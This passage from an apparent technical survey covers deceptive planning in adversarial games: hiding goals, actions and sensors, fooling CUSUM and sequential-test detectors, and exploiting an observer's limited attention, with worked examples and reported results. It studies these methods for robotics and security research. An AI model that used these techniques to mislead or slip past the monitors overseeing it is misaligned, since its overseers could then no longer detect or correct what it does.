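Her revised belief also depends on where she gets the probabilities of each type's moves. Suppose type B copies type A and goes left 80% of the time. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium she knows this, so the two types look alike and her belief in B stays at 10% whatever she sees. If she still expects B to go left only 20% of the time, three moves to the left push her belief in B below 0.2%. The agent can lead her to a false conclusion on average only in this second case, though in equilibrium it can still keep her from learning.

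Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, derive the probabilities from an expectation of efficiency. Their observer watches an agent heading for one of several goals but takes no part herself. She expects it to keep its costs low, with some random departures from the best route. An efficiency parameter α sets how much randomness she expects. At α = 1, her belief in goal G is approximately proportional to

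Pr(G) · exp(V_G(current state) − V_G(start)),

where V_G(s) is roughly minus the cost of getting from s to G. For example, if the agent starts ten steps from each of two equally likely goals and is now six steps from one and eight from the other, she puts the odds at about e² to 1, or 88%, in favour of the nearer goal.

The route taken so far cancels out of the formula, because its cost is the same whichever goal the agent has. The adversary therefore draws the same conclusion from a direct approach as from a long detour that ends in the same place. If she expects nearly random movement, she learns nothing from watching, so the agent can't mislead her and may as well take the shortest path. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (2022) applies the same principle to an adversary who watches a team and infers how it will divide itself among several goals.

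### Sequential hypothesis testing

A classical sequential test adds up the same log-likelihood ratios and has two stopping points, one for accepting each hypothesis. If the adversary in the left-right example stops once her total reaches +4 or −4, she takes just under five rounds on average and accepts the wrong hypothesis one time in 65. Unlike CUSUM, the test assumes that a single hypothesis holds throughout.

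Zhou, Ralston and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems*, build such a test into the deceiver's own objective. The deceiver steers a moving object and tries to keep its velocity close to a target, while the adversary sees only its position. The deceiver can also apply an extra push that shifts the position and does nothing for the task. The adversary's null hypothesis is that there is no push, and the alternative is that the push follows a particular pattern. The deceiver wants her to believe in the pattern, so it minimises

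(cost of the task) − λ · E[log L],

where L is the likelihood of the observed motion under the alternative divided by its likelihood under the null. The weight λ sets how much the deceiver will sacrifice to mislead her. At the largest value the theory allows, the push follows the pattern exactly.

In simulations, raising the weight λ from 0 to 0.075 quadrupled the task cost, from 0.33 to 1.32. The average of log L rose from −97 to −70, which still overwhelmingly favours the null hypothesis, so an adversary who ran this test would have concluded that nothing unusual was happening. This λ was only 12% of the maximum, so a deceiver who used a larger weight might do better.

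More basically, the adversary could not calculate L, because it depends on the object's velocity, which she can't see. The test represents how the deceiver thinks she reasons. Despite its name, it also covers a fixed period and has no stopping points.

Zhou and colleagues then let the real adversary exploit this idea. She moves first and secretly influences which pattern the deceiver tries to plant, steering the deceiver towards planting none. After two rounds in a simulation, the deceiver had almost stopped misdirecting her. The game is leader-follower and runs in continuous time, so the result does not carry over directly to simultaneous moves. It does show that a deceiver who relies on a model of the adversary's reasoning is vulnerable if she can tamper with that model.

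### Limited attention

An adversary may also miss evidence because she is looking elsewhere. Karabag, Milzman and Topcu (2025), in *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness*, study a concurrent zero-sum game in which she can use only some of the available sensors each round. Her information is therefore imperfect, and she wrongly assumes that the agent is playing its equilibrium strategy.

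She values a sensor by how much it helps with decisions that matter. For each state s, let H(s) be her remaining uncertainty about whether the game is in s after she reads the chosen sensors. Let Δ(s) be the difference in value between the best and worst of her usual ways of playing there. She chooses sensors to make

Σ H(s) · Δ(s), summed over all states,

as small as she can within her budget, adding the most useful sensor first. A driver does something similar by watching the car directly ahead and ignoring the rest of the traffic. If the agent plays as she expects and the sum never exceeds κ, she loses at most κ/(1 − γ) compared with seeing everything, where γ is the discount factor.

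H(s) measures how sure she is, whether or not she is right. If she is certain of the wrong state, she has no uncertainty left to reduce, so no sensor seems worth using.

Karabag and colleagues assume that the agent sees the adversary's sensor readings, so it can work out her belief and how likely she is to choose each action. The agent then picks its best reply for the current round, valuing the next state as if both players would return to equilibrium from there. The researchers proved that this never leaves the agent worse off than equilibrium play.

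The test used an 11-by-11 grid. An attacker tries to reach the top row as far as possible from a defender, who can only move along that row. Each round, the defender can check either the attacker's horizontal or vertical position, but not both. The defender's score is minus the final distance between them, slightly discounted.

| Situation | Defender's average score |
|---|---|
| Both players see everything | −0.894 |
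| Limited sensors, attacker plays as expected | −0.958 |
| Limited sensors, attacker exploits her beliefs | −2.876 |

Limited attention hurts the defender very little until the attacker exploits it, which increases the final distance from about one cell to about three. In equilibrium, the attacker saves its sideways moves until late, when the defender has no time to follow, so she spends the early rounds checking how close it is to the top row. The deceptive attacker instead moves sideways during those early rounds.

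By the eighth step the adversary's horizontal sensor usually gives the correct position, but she dismisses the readings as noise because they conflict with what she expects. Her beliefs improve only after repeated readings. She never questions her assumption about the agent's strategy, though a change detector might have helped her notice the mismatch sooner. In 100 randomly generated games, exploiting her beliefs improved the agent's results under every method of choosing sensors except the one where she already knew the state.

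### Why planners need a rule with finite memory

To plan against a learning adversary, the agent has to include her hypothesis in the state of its planning problem. If her next hypothesis can depend on the entire history, the state has to include the history too. There are infinitely many histories, so the problem then has infinitely many states, even on a tiny map.

Li and colleagues avoid this by grouping histories. Two histories belong to the same class if they lead to the same hypothesis now and will continue to do so whatever happens next. If there are finitely many classes, the game reduces to a finite Markov decision process with at most

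(map states) × (history classes) × (stages of the task) × (hypotheses)

states. The set update qualifies easily, because the list can grow only until it contains every action. For CUSUM, they limit the adversary to a sliding window of recent play, so that two histories with the same ending count as the same.

The window has to be short because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with its length. In one of their examples, the agent has four moves and the adversary has four places for a trap, which makes 16 combinations in one round, 256 sequences over two rounds, and more than a million over five. They chose a window of two rounds as a reasonable compromise between memory and accuracy. But a short window also limits what the adversary can detect. In the left-right example, two moves can add at most 2.77 to the score, so it would never reach a threshold of 3.

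Shi and colleagues keep the score itself and round it. With a threshold of 2, they divide the range into ten steps of 0.2 and round every score to the midpoint of its step. An observation that changes the score by less than 0.1 leaves it in the same step, so small pieces of evidence never accumulate. In a real detector they would, so the agent could overestimate how long a subtle deviation will go unnoticed.

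Bayesian beliefs are harder to plan with because they can take any value between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues note that allowing them would make the planning problem continuous. Savas and colleagues avoid this because their observer's belief depends only on the start and the current state, so they can calculate every possible belief beforehand. Karabag and colleagues have the agent look only one round ahead, since the computation grows exponentially with the number of rounds considered.

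### Evidence about real opponents

The best-supported assumption is that people expect others to pursue goals efficiently. Savas and colleagues cite 1995 work by Gergely and colleagues on how one-year-olds interpret actions, and they ran two studies in which adults recruited online saw part of a path through a grid and guessed where it was going.

In the first study, 320 people each saw between 25% and 90% of a path with two possible goals. Paths planned with the efficiency model produced ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest path, and twice as many as an earlier method that improves a path by small local changes. But simply going to the decoy goal first and then to the real one worked about as well. Because that strategy relies on a much cruder picture of the observer, the study is weak evidence for the detailed model.

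In the second study, with 240 people and four possible goals, the model-based path misled people significantly more than the decoy-first path. It was no better than the local method at producing wrong first guesses, but it did better when people also named the goal they thought second most likely. This suggests that it helps to predict how an observer will spread her suspicions over several goals, at least when there are enough of them.

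Both studies tested passive observers, who each saw one path, faced no penalty for guessing wrong, and could not stop the agent. A guard in a concurrent game has to act while she is still unsure, and her moves affect what she sees next. She may also suspect a trick, since she knows she has an opponent.

Li and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Karabag and colleagues provide no comparable evidence for concurrent games, because all three groups used simulated adversaries that followed the assumed rule. Karabag and colleagues draw on psychological research showing that people can miss large, unexpected changes when their attention is elsewhere, but they did not test whether their formula approximates how people choose what to watch.

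CUSUM and sequential tests are more plausible models of the adversary when it is a machine. Engineers use these methods to monitor systems, so an automated guard might run the exact rule in the model. The agent would still need to know the guard's threshold and which alternatives it checks for.

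## Hiding the goal: planning against a predicted adversary

Early research on hiding a goal mostly assumed an observer who watches and guesses but cannot interfere. In the concurrent game of Li and colleagues, the adversary tries each round to block whatever she thinks the agent is doing. The agent predicts both her guess and her response, and looks for moves that make her respond in a way that helps it. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), by Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, makes a similar change to path planning by letting the observer interfere with the agent.

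### A guess and a response to it

The model starts with a concurrent game graph and the agent's true task φ₁, a formula in temporal logic. The adversary does not know φ₁, but she has a set X of hypotheses about it and an initial hypothesis x₀. Each hypothesis x defines a zero-sum game G(x) on the same graph, in which the agent tries to satisfy x and the adversary tries to prevent it. If she never changed her hypothesis, the interaction would be a static level-2 hypergame, in which she plays her equilibrium strategy for G(x₀) throughout and the agent plays its best response.

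In the dynamic version, the adversary uses the inference function η to revise her hypothesis during play. After a history h, she plays her equilibrium strategy for G(x), where x = η(x₀, h). Li and colleagues call this a *behaviourally subjectively rationalizable strategy*. It is "behavioural" because her choice depends on which game she perceives when she acts. She never considers that the agent may have made a move to change her hypothesis.

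To plan against the adversary, the agent tracks the map state s, the history h, its own progress q through the task, and her hypothesis x. A single step can change only some of these. For example, a step towards a room the agent doesn't need leaves q unchanged but may change x. The planner can therefore weigh progress on the task against a useful change in what the adversary believes.

### Turning the game into a planning problem

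Li and colleagues make the problem finite with four assumptions:

1. The set X of hypotheses is finite.
2. The inference function sorts all histories h into finitely many classes [h].
3. In each game G(x), the adversary has only one equilibrium strategy.
4. That strategy is memoryless, so it depends only on the current map state.

Together, these let the agent look up her behaviour from x and s alone. Assuming that her strategy is memoryless is convenient but not essential. If a hypothesis were itself a task with two steps, she would have to remember how far the agent had got, and the planner could add that memory to the state.

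The planner solves G(x) for every x and substitutes her strategy π₂ˣ into the transition rule. If the agent takes action a₁ in state (s, [h], q, x), the probability that the map state becomes s′ is

Σ π₂ˣ(a₂ | s) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over her actions a₂.

s′ and the two actions then determine the new history class, task stage and hypothesis. The result is a Markov decision process whose target states are those in which q marks φ₁ as complete.

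A small example shows how this calculation leads to deception. A robot has to get through door C, and the adversary thinks it wants either B or C. In the first round, the robot steps towards one of the doors, and the adversary adopts that door as her hypothesis. In the second round, the robot tries a door while she blocks the one she thinks it wants. The robot can still switch doors, but if it does, it slips and fails one time in ten.

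If the robot steps towards C, the adversary blocks C and the robot never gets through. If it steps towards B and then switches to C, it gets through with probability 0.9. The best plan is therefore to step towards B, although B is useless to the robot and the step makes its task harder. The planner finds this deceptive plan without any instruction to deceive, because it maximises only the probability of success and the state includes the adversary's hypothesis.

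The process has O(|S| · N · |Q| · |X|) states, where N is the number of history classes and |Q| is the number of task stages. The main experiment has 256 remembered action sequences, five task stages and three hypotheses, so each map state can appear in 256 × 5 × 3 = 3,840 versions, even if the memory records only actions. Solving the process takes time polynomial in its size.

Li and colleagues prove that the optimal policy of this process is the agent's subjectively rationalizable strategy in the dynamic hypergame, provided that the four assumptions hold and the agent is right about η. No other strategy then gives the agent a better chance of completing φ₁ against this adversary. The proof is short because the process already includes the adversary's response to everything the agent might do. The lemma concerns the highest achievable probability of completing φ₁, not sure or almost-sure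 winning, and gives no guarantee against an adversary who behaves differently.

### The robot and the trap

Li and colleagues tested the method on a small grid. A robot has to visit rooms A and C without hitting an obstacle, and it must not enter B before it has visited C. In temporal logic, the task is

φ₁ = (¬obs U A) ∧ (¬(B ∨ obs) U C),

where obs marks an obstacle and U means "until". The adversary has one trap and can move it each round to any of four cells. She and the robot move at the same time, and she wins if the robot enters the cell that holds the trap.

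She has three hypotheses, which are that the robot wants to reach A, B or C while avoiding obstacles. For each hypothesis x and map state s, she chooses the trap position a₂ that gives

min over a₂ of max over π₁ of Pr(the robot satisfies x | s, a₂).

This is the best position against a robot that wants x and can see where the trap is. She revises x with a CUSUM change detector. For comparison, Li and colleagues computed the equilibrium of the game in which she knows φ₁.

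The robot completed its task with probability 97.23% when the adversary did not know the task and 33.55% when she did. Li (2022), the lead author, repeats the study in a doctoral thesis, *Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Systems under Temporal Logic Specifications*, and reports lower probabilities of 66.96% and 29.69%, respectively.

| Version | Adversary does not know the task | Adversary knows the task | Difference | Ratio |
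|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 97.23% | 33.55% | 63.68 points | 2.90 |
| Li | 66.96% | 29.69% | 37.27 points | 2.26 |

Both versions have the same task, number of trap cells and length of adversary memory, and the thesis does not explain why their results differ. It defines the "value of deceit" as the ratio in the last column. The more common measure is the difference, which fell by more than 26 points. In both versions, the robot is more than twice as likely to succeed when the adversary does not know the robot's task.

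The thesis also describes one run. The robot first moves up, and the adversary concludes that its goal is B. She still believes this when the robot reaches cell (2, 4), so she puts the trap in the cell to its right. The robot goes left instead. She then realises that its goal is C, but can no longer stop it.

She is easy to steer because her detector reacts to very little evidence. Its threshold in the thesis is 0.12, and e^0.12 ≈ 1.13, so she changes her hypothesis once her recent observations are about 13% more likely under another one. With a higher threshold, the robot would have to feint for longer and sacrifice more to mislead her, but she would also take longer to notice the truth.

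The researchers then limited how often she could move the trap. On the first map, any delay between moves let the robot complete its task easily, so they designed a second map with three trap cells and tried delays of up to three steps. The robot knew the length of the delay and planned around it, and its chances improved as the delay grew. On an ordinary desktop computer, solving the adversary's games took about 5 seconds and solving the robot's planning problem took 140.

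### Deception or predictability?

The gap between 97.23% and 33.55% can't be attributed to hiding the task alone, because the two adversaries also choose their actions differently. The informed adversary plays her equilibrium strategy, which can be random. The uninformed adversary follows a fixed rule, and the robot knows both that rule and her hypothesis, so it knows where the trap will be before it moves.

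In the two-route game, if the guard follows a fixed rule that the agent knows instead of tossing a coin, the agent's chances rise from ½ to 1, even though the agent has hidden nothing. Comparing the uninformed adversary with the informed one therefore requires two further cases, which neither the paper nor the thesis reports.

| Adversary | Two-route game | Two-door example | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|
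| Knows the task and plays her equilibrium strategy | ½ | 0 | 33.55% |
| Knows the task but follows a rule the agent can foresee | 1 | 0 | Not reported |
| Does not know the task and chooses at random | No secret | ½ | Not reported |
| Does not know the task and follows a rule the agent can foresee | No secret | 0.9 | 97.23% |

In the two-door example, a guard who knows the robot wants C always blocks C, so the robot never gets through. A guard who doesn't know, and tosses a coin whatever the robot does, lets it through half the time. The original guard, who blocks the door the robot steps towards, lets it through 90% of the time. Her ignorance therefore raises the robot's chance of getting through by 50 percentage points even if it can't predict her choice, and predicting and steering that choice adds another 40.

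No grid-world experiment separates the gain from predicting the adversary from the gain from hiding the task, so what follows is inferred from the setup. Let D be the robot's chance of success against an adversary who knows φ₁ but places the trap by a foreseeable rule. D is at least 33.55%, because the robot's equilibrium strategy achieves at least that against any adversary. The gap of 63.68 points splits into D − 33.55, which comes from predictability alone, and 97.23 − D, which comes from hiding the task. Hiding the task would add about 7 points if D were 90%, and about 57 if D were 40%.

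Predictability seems to matter a lot here. The adversary's rule assumes that the robot sees the trap before moving, although the players move at the same time. In the two-route game, a guard following this rule would think it makes no difference which route she covers, because an agent that sees her choice always gets through. She would pass up a coin toss, which would stop the agent half the time. Her rule can therefore work poorly even in the game she thinks she is playing, and it does not match the theory, in which she plays an equilibrium of a simultaneous-move game.

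Predictable players can also be exploited in practice. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had six language models play matching pennies, a game like the two-route one but with unequal prizes and no hidden goals. The opponent chose its action using half of each model's replies, then played against the other half. It earned 16% to 56% more than its equilibrium payoff. When the models could use a randomiser, the opponent's gain fell to at most 14%, and for one model it disappeared.

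The run described in the thesis supports the other explanation. The adversary guarded the way to B while the robot went to C, and she would have had no reason to guard B if she had known the task. Still, the robot knew that she would put the trap on the right. An informed adversary using the same kind of rule might have put it on the left, but the robot would have known that too and might have found a way around it.

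The adversary also can never discover the true task, because all her hypotheses are single goals and φ₁ is not one of them. Li and colleagues justify this by assuming that she tries to infer only the robot's current subgoal. But this means she never learns that the robot must avoid B before it visits A, and after that visit she cannot reason that only C is left. An adversary whose hypotheses included tasks with several steps could do better, even if she started out not knowing that the task was φ₁. The high completion rate is therefore good evidence that the planner exploits an adversary who is uninformed, predictable and unable to represent the true task, but we can't infer from it how much of the robot's advantage would remain against a more capable one.

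In *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025), an attacker heads for one of two goals, and a defender who does not know which one sends resources to one of them after each move. She randomises, choosing the more likely goal with a probability that depends on how much new progress the attacker has just made towards it. If the attacker really is heading for that goal, the attacker does no better on average than if the defender had known the goal from the start. The defender sees each move before she responds, so this result does not automatically apply to simultaneous-move games.

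### Checking the prediction during play

Since the plan depends on the predicted adversary, Li and colleagues give the agent a way to check whether the real one matches. After each round, it calculates two likelihoods for the actions she has taken so far:

- L₀ is their probability under the predicted strategy.
- L₁ is their probability under a strategy fitted to her play, which uses the frequency with which she has chosen each action in each state.

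If the prediction is right, the statistic −2 ln(L₀/L₁) approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for each estimated frequency. The agent raises the alarm if the statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of that distribution, which would happen only about 5% of the time if the prediction were right.

In the test on the second map, the adversary followed the predicted strategy for four steps and then chose at random. The alarm went off at step 7. This was an easy case because the predicted strategy was deterministic, so a single unpredicted action had probability zero and would send the statistic to infinity. The two-step delay therefore suggests that her actions at steps 5 and 6 happened to match the prediction, not that the test needed time to gather evidence.

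A prediction that she will randomise is much harder to check. Suppose the agent expects her to toss a coin at a junction, but she covers the right-hand route 70% of the time. The agent would need around 30 visits to that junction before it could expect an alarm. If it passes through each junction only once, the test cannot detect any bias. Whichever way she goes, L₀ halves and L₁ stays at 1, so the statistic is the same. The check is therefore most useful against deterministic adversaries, who are also the easiest to exploit.

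An alarm may also come too late. A trap can end the game in one move, and even if the robot survives, it may already be somewhere it would have avoided against a stronger opponent. Li and colleagues suggest one repair, giving the predicted adversary a longer memory if the alarm shows that the chosen window was wrong. They leave to future work more general ways of adapting the plan.

### When the agent is wrong about its opponent

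On the first map, the robot's equilibrium strategy guarantees it a 33.55% chance of success against any adversary, while its deceptive plan has no such guarantee. If the plan always fails when the prediction is wrong, the robot should be at least 33.55/97.23 ≈ 35% sure of its prediction before relying on the plan, or 44% sure using the thesis's figures. The threshold is higher if the equilibrium strategy would succeed more than 33.55% of the time against the predicted adversary.

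The adversary may also learn between encounters. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, found that existing methods of hiding a destination become much less effective when the observer learns from previous journeys. Their observer only guesses and does not interfere, but a trap-setter could learn in the same way. She could also protect herself without discovering the deception. Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021), in *Metagames and Hypergames for Deception-Robust Control*, developed defense strategies for physical systems that limit an attacker's payoff even if the defender never detects the attack.

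Agents can protect themselves by exploiting the prediction only partly. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, apply this idea to small poker and dice games. Their agent solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the predicted strategy with weight p and otherwise plays as well as possible. The solution is the equilibrium strategy at p = 0 and the best response to the prediction at p = 1. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much more it could lose than equilibrium play against an opponent who knew it. Against one opponent in a small form of poker, the strategy for p = ½ captured 46% of the gain from a full best response, with only 6% of the best response's exploitability.

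Before using a strategy, Li and Huang's agent also calculates the strategy's worst-case expected loss and rejects it if the loss is over a set budget. The calculation does not use the prediction, so an incorrect prediction can reduce the agent's gain but cannot push the expected loss over budget. A trap-avoiding robot could in principle make the same check, because once it has chosen its plan, it can find the adversary's most damaging response by solving a Markov decision process. For hidden actions, Shi and colleagues instead plan around a lower bound on the payoff when the adversary may adapt in unexpected ways.

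### When there is more than one equilibrium

An agent that knows the adversary's hypothesis may still be unable to predict her actions. Suppose she thinks the robot wants to reach B, and she can stop it by putting the trap in either of two cells. Both cells are equally good in the game she perceives. But if one of them also blocks the way to C, the robot's real goal, its chance of success could be 0 or 1 depending on which she picks. Li and colleagues therefore assume that she has only one equilibrium strategy for each hypothesis.

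The assumption may well fail in their own example. According to the thesis, the traps on the first map can only go near B and C. If the adversary thinks the robot wants A, several trap positions may be equally useless in many parts of the map. Her rule needs a way to break these ties, and the robot needs to know how she breaks them.

In the thesis, Li replaces the assumption with *quantal response*, in which she chooses better actions more often but not always. The probability of each action is proportional to

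exp(λ · expected future payoff from that action),

where λ measures how precisely she optimises. At λ = 0 she chooses completely at random, and as λ grows she approaches a best response. For example, if λ = 10 and one of two trap positions is 10 percentage points more likely to stop the robot, she chooses it 73% of the time. If the two are equally good, she chooses each half the time, so ties no longer make the prediction ambiguous.

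This version of the model also assumes that the agent knows the correct λ. The thesis's experiments don't test it, because they use the deterministic trap rule. For future work, Li also mentions learning during play which equilibrium strategy the adversary uses, or finding a plan that works reasonably well against every equilibrium strategy.

### When the players see different things

The method relies on both players seeing the same history, which lets the agent calculate x = η(x₀, h) and so know what the adversary currently believes. If she misses part of the play, her hypothesis depends on a history that the agent may not know. For example, a robot might feint towards B when she isn't looking, then head for C in the belief that she is guarding B, when she is still guarding C.

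The problem is manageable when the adversary alone has a limited view and the agent knows what she has seen, as in Karabag and colleagues' model of limited attention. When both players have limited views, the agent has to consider many histories that the adversary might have seen, each of which could lead to a different hypothesis. She also may not know what the agent has seen. Li and colleagues warn that the agent's model of her perceptual game can then diverge from the game she perceives, and that their method does not easily extend to this case.

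## Hiding an action when the goal must be reached for certain

The trap-avoiding robot's 97% chance of success holds only against the one adversary it predicted. Kulkarni and Fu looked for guarantees that hold against a whole class of adversaries. They studied turn-based games with secret actions, in which each move has a fixed outcome and both players see every move. They proved that hiding actions never adds positions from which the agent surely wins, but can add positions from which it wins with probability one, provided that the adversary chooses at random among the moves she thinks are safe.

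### Moves that only look safe

Let A be the agent's full set of actions and X the set that the adversary currently thinks the agent has. G(X) is the game in which the agent has only the actions in X, and Win(X) is the set of positions from which the agent surely wins that game. From every other position of G(X), the adversary can keep the agent from the target forever.

When the agent uses an unfamiliar action, the adversary adds it to her list X by the set update described earlier. Kulkarni and Fu draw these changes as an *inference graph*. Each node is a game G(X) that she might believe she is playing, and an arrow labelled a leads from G(X) to G(X′) if seeing a would change her list from X to X′. They then combine this graph with the true game to form a larger game that only the agent knows about. Its states are pairs (s, X), where s is the position. The agent's actions can change both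 s and X, while the adversary's actions change only s.

At (s, X), the adversary considers a move safe if it leads to a position outside Win(X). Kulkarni and Fu call such moves *perceptually permissive* and assume that she always chooses one. A move is truly safe if it leads outside Win(A).

The relation between the two kinds of safety follows from a *monotonicity property*: if X is contained in Y, then Win(X) is contained in Win(Y). The proof follows the algorithm that finds winning positions by working backwards from the target. In both games it starts from the same target set. Suppose that every position found so far in G(X) has also turned up in G(Y), and consider the next one found in G(X):

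- If it is the agent's turn there, some action in X leads to a position already found. That action is also in Y, so the position belongs to Win(Y).
- If it is the adversary's turn, all her moves lead to positions already found. She has the same moves in both games, so the position again belongs to Win(Y).

A truly safe move leads outside Win(A), so it also leads outside the smaller set Win(X). Every truly safe move therefore looks safe to her, whatever she believes, but she may also mistake a dangerous move for a safe one.

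### Why a hidden action cannot make a win sure

Suppose the play is at a position outside Win(A). If it is the agent's turn, none of its actions leads into Win(A), because otherwise the position would itself belong to Win(A). If it is the adversary's turn, she has at least one truly safe move, and it looks safe to her. She might choose such a move every time, and then the play would never reach the target.

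An adversary that doesn't know about the hidden action can still choose the right moves by luck, and a sure win has to cover that possibility, however unlikely it is. The positions from which the agent surely wins by hiding actions are therefore exactly those in Win(A), from which it would win even if the adversary knew everything. Hiding an action can still be useful, since it might let the agent win almost every game from a position outside Win(A).

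### The four-state example

Kulkarni and Fu illustrate both results with a four-position game. Play starts at s₂, and the agent's goal is to reach s₀.

| Position | Whose turn | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | Target reached | |
| s₁ | Agent | a₁ leads to s₀; a₂ does not |
| s₂ | Adversary | b₁ leads to s₁; b₂ leads to s₃ |
| s₃ | Agent | a₁ and a₂ both lead to s₂ |

An adversary who knows about a₁ chooses b₂ every time, and the play goes back and forth between s₂ and s₃ forever. So Win(A) contains only s₀ and s₁.

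Now suppose that she thinks the agent has only a₂. In that game nothing leads to s₀, so b₁ and b₂ look equally safe. The agent uses a₂ whenever it is at s₃, waits for her to choose b₁, and then uses a₁ to reach the target. If she chooses evenly between her two moves at each visit to s₂, the probability that the agent has won after n visits is

1 − (1/2)ⁿ,

counting the final step from s₁. This is 97% after five visits and 99.9% after ten. She could still choose b₂ forever, so the win is almost sure but not sure.

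The agent must not use a₁ at s₃. Using a₁ would take it to s₂, just as a₂ would, but the adversary would see the new action. She would realise that the agent can win from s₁ and would choose b₂ from then on, reducing the agent's chance of winning from one to zero.

### Finding the new winning positions

For larger games, Kulkarni and Fu assume that the adversary gives every apparently safe move a positive probability, which depends only on the current position and her current list. Their algorithm starts with all pairs (s, X) in which s belongs to Win(A), and repeats two steps:

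1. Find the dead ends, which are the pairs from which no action by the agent and no apparently safe move by the adversary can ever bring the play into the current set.
2. Replace the current set with all the pairs from which the agent can avoid these dead ends forever, whichever apparently safe moves the adversary chooses.

In the four-state example, s₂ and s₃ are dead ends once the adversary knows about a₁. Until then, the agent can avoid those dead ends by using a₂, so the algorithm adds s₂ and s₃ for the case where she doesn't know about a₁.

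The agent wins from every added pair because it can stay within the set and, from each pair, has a positive probability of getting closer to Win(A). Since there are finitely many pairs, for some N and some p > 0, the agent reaches Win(A) within N rounds with probability at least p, wherever it starts. The probability that it has not reached Win(A) after mN rounds is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which goes to zero as m grows.

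The exact probabilities affect how long the agent waits but not whether it eventually wins, so the agent needs to know much less about the adversary than the trap-avoiding robot did.

### Capture the flag

Kulkarni and Fu tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid divided into two territories. The agent has to take both flags from the adversary's territory, which she cannot leave. She thinks it can only move in the four compass directions, as she does, but it can also jump over walls and cut through fences. Cutting a fence has a further disadvantage for the agent, because she can then use the gap too. If she sees one jump, she learns that the agent can jump in all four directions, but not that it can cut fences. The inference graph therefore has four nodes, for her knowing about neither ability, only jumping, only fence-cutting, or both.

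| Task | Positions | Agent wins if she knows all its actions | Agent surely wins by hiding actions | Agent almost surely wins by hiding actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take both flags in any order | 6,388 | 6,133 | 6,133 | 6,370 |
| Take flag 1, then flag 2, without a collision | 4,880 | 4,724 | 4,724 | 4,868 |

Hiding the action adds no positions from which the agent is sure to win, as the theorem implies. Under the weaker standard, hiding lets the agent win from 237 of the 255 positions where it would otherwise lose in the first task, and from 144 of 156 in the second. Kulkarni and Fu call these fractions, 0.93 and 0.92, the value of deception. Because they count positions, they can't be compared with a difference in payoff. They also make the gain look larger than it is on this map. In the first task, the agent wins from 96% of positions without hiding anything and from 99.7% with hiding.

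In the 2020 first version of the paper, Kulkarni and Fu used a 4-by-4 grid on which a robot hides three diagonal moves. The number of winning positions rose from 934 to 1,172, out of 2,048. In both experiments they calculated the winning positions from the rules of the game and did not run the plans against an opponent, so the results depend entirely on how the adversary chooses among moves that look safe.

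### Would the adversary randomise?

Rationality alone does not require the adversary to randomize. As *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) explains, both players have optimal deterministic strategies in turn-based games of this kind. In the four-state example, an adversary who always chooses b₁ loses at once, and one who always chooses b₂ never loses, yet both act rationally in the game they believe they are playing. A guard who prefers to keep intruders as far from the target as possible might well choose b₂ every time, even if she thought b₁ was just as safe.

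A small chance of a mistake is enough if it stays constant. If she chooses b₁ with probability 1% at each visit, the agent still wins with probability one, though it has to wait 100 visits on average. But if the probability is ¼ on the first visit, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, the probability that she never chooses b₁ is

(1 − ¼)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = ½.

The agent then has only an even chance of ever winning, although every apparently safe move has positive probability at every visit. The theorem therefore also requires that her probabilities must not shrink toward zero over time. Kulkarni and Fu ensure this by giving her a memoryless strategy.

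The agent benefits only if the adversary is mistaken about which actions the agent has and is also willing to vary her own choices. An adversary who knows all the agent's actions can choose at random among her safe moves without ever making a mistake, because each of those moves keeps the play outside Win(A).

An agent that relies on the assumption also risks little, because outside Win(A) it has no guarantee to lose by trying deception. The trap-avoiding robot, in contrast, risked its equilibrium guarantee.

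### Hiding a sensor

An agent can also hide a sensor, and in that case it may win with probability one without any assumption that the adversary randomises. Udupa, Hemida and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs*, studied an agent that moves through an uncertain environment and relies on sensors to find out where it is. Each round has four steps:

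1. The agent chooses an action and a set of sensors to query.
2. Chance determines the agent's new position.
3. The adversary, who sees the position and the query, jams some of the sensors.
4. The agent reads the queried sensors that she did not jam, and rules out positions that do not fit the readings.

The adversary does not know about one sensor until the agent queries it. After the query, she needs a *reaction delay* of τ rounds before she can jam the sensor, for instance because she has to install equipment nearby. The agent knows τ.

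In a small example from Udupa and colleagues, the agent moves at random from the starting position to either s₂ or s₃. Action b leads to the goal from s₂ but to a dead end from s₃, and action a does the reverse. Only sensor B can tell the two positions apart. The agent can query two sensors at a time, and the adversary can jam one. If she knows about B, she jams it and the agent has to guess. If B is hidden and the delay is one round, the agent queries A and B on its first move. She can jam only A, so the agent learns its position from B and reaches the goal.

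This does not contradict the theorem about hidden actions, because its proof relies on the adversary having the same moves whatever she believes, and here her ignorance removes one. Jamming B would stop the agent, but she cannot jam a sensor she has not heard of or cannot yet reach. The agent's plan works against every attack that is reasonable in the game she perceives, so the agent does not have to wait for her to make a mistake.

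### When to query it

A query reveals the secret sensor, so the agent must choose when to make it. Udupa and colleagues work backwards. They first solve the *delay-attack game*, which starts with the query, to find the situations in which the agent wins with probability one despite the coming attacks. They then solve the *initial game*, in which the agent tries to reach one of those situations before making the query. The planner tracks the true position, the set of positions the agent considers possible, and how long ago the agent revealed the sensor.

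They also prove that a hidden sensor cannot help if the agent can already win with probability one using the sensors that the adversary knows about, or if the adversary can keep the agent from the goal even when it sees everything. In the remaining situations, where the agent has some chance of success but no certainty, an action that surprises the adversary without querying the hidden sensor gains nothing, because the only actions she rules out are those that would let her win for certain. The agent should therefore play as she expects until it queries the sensor.

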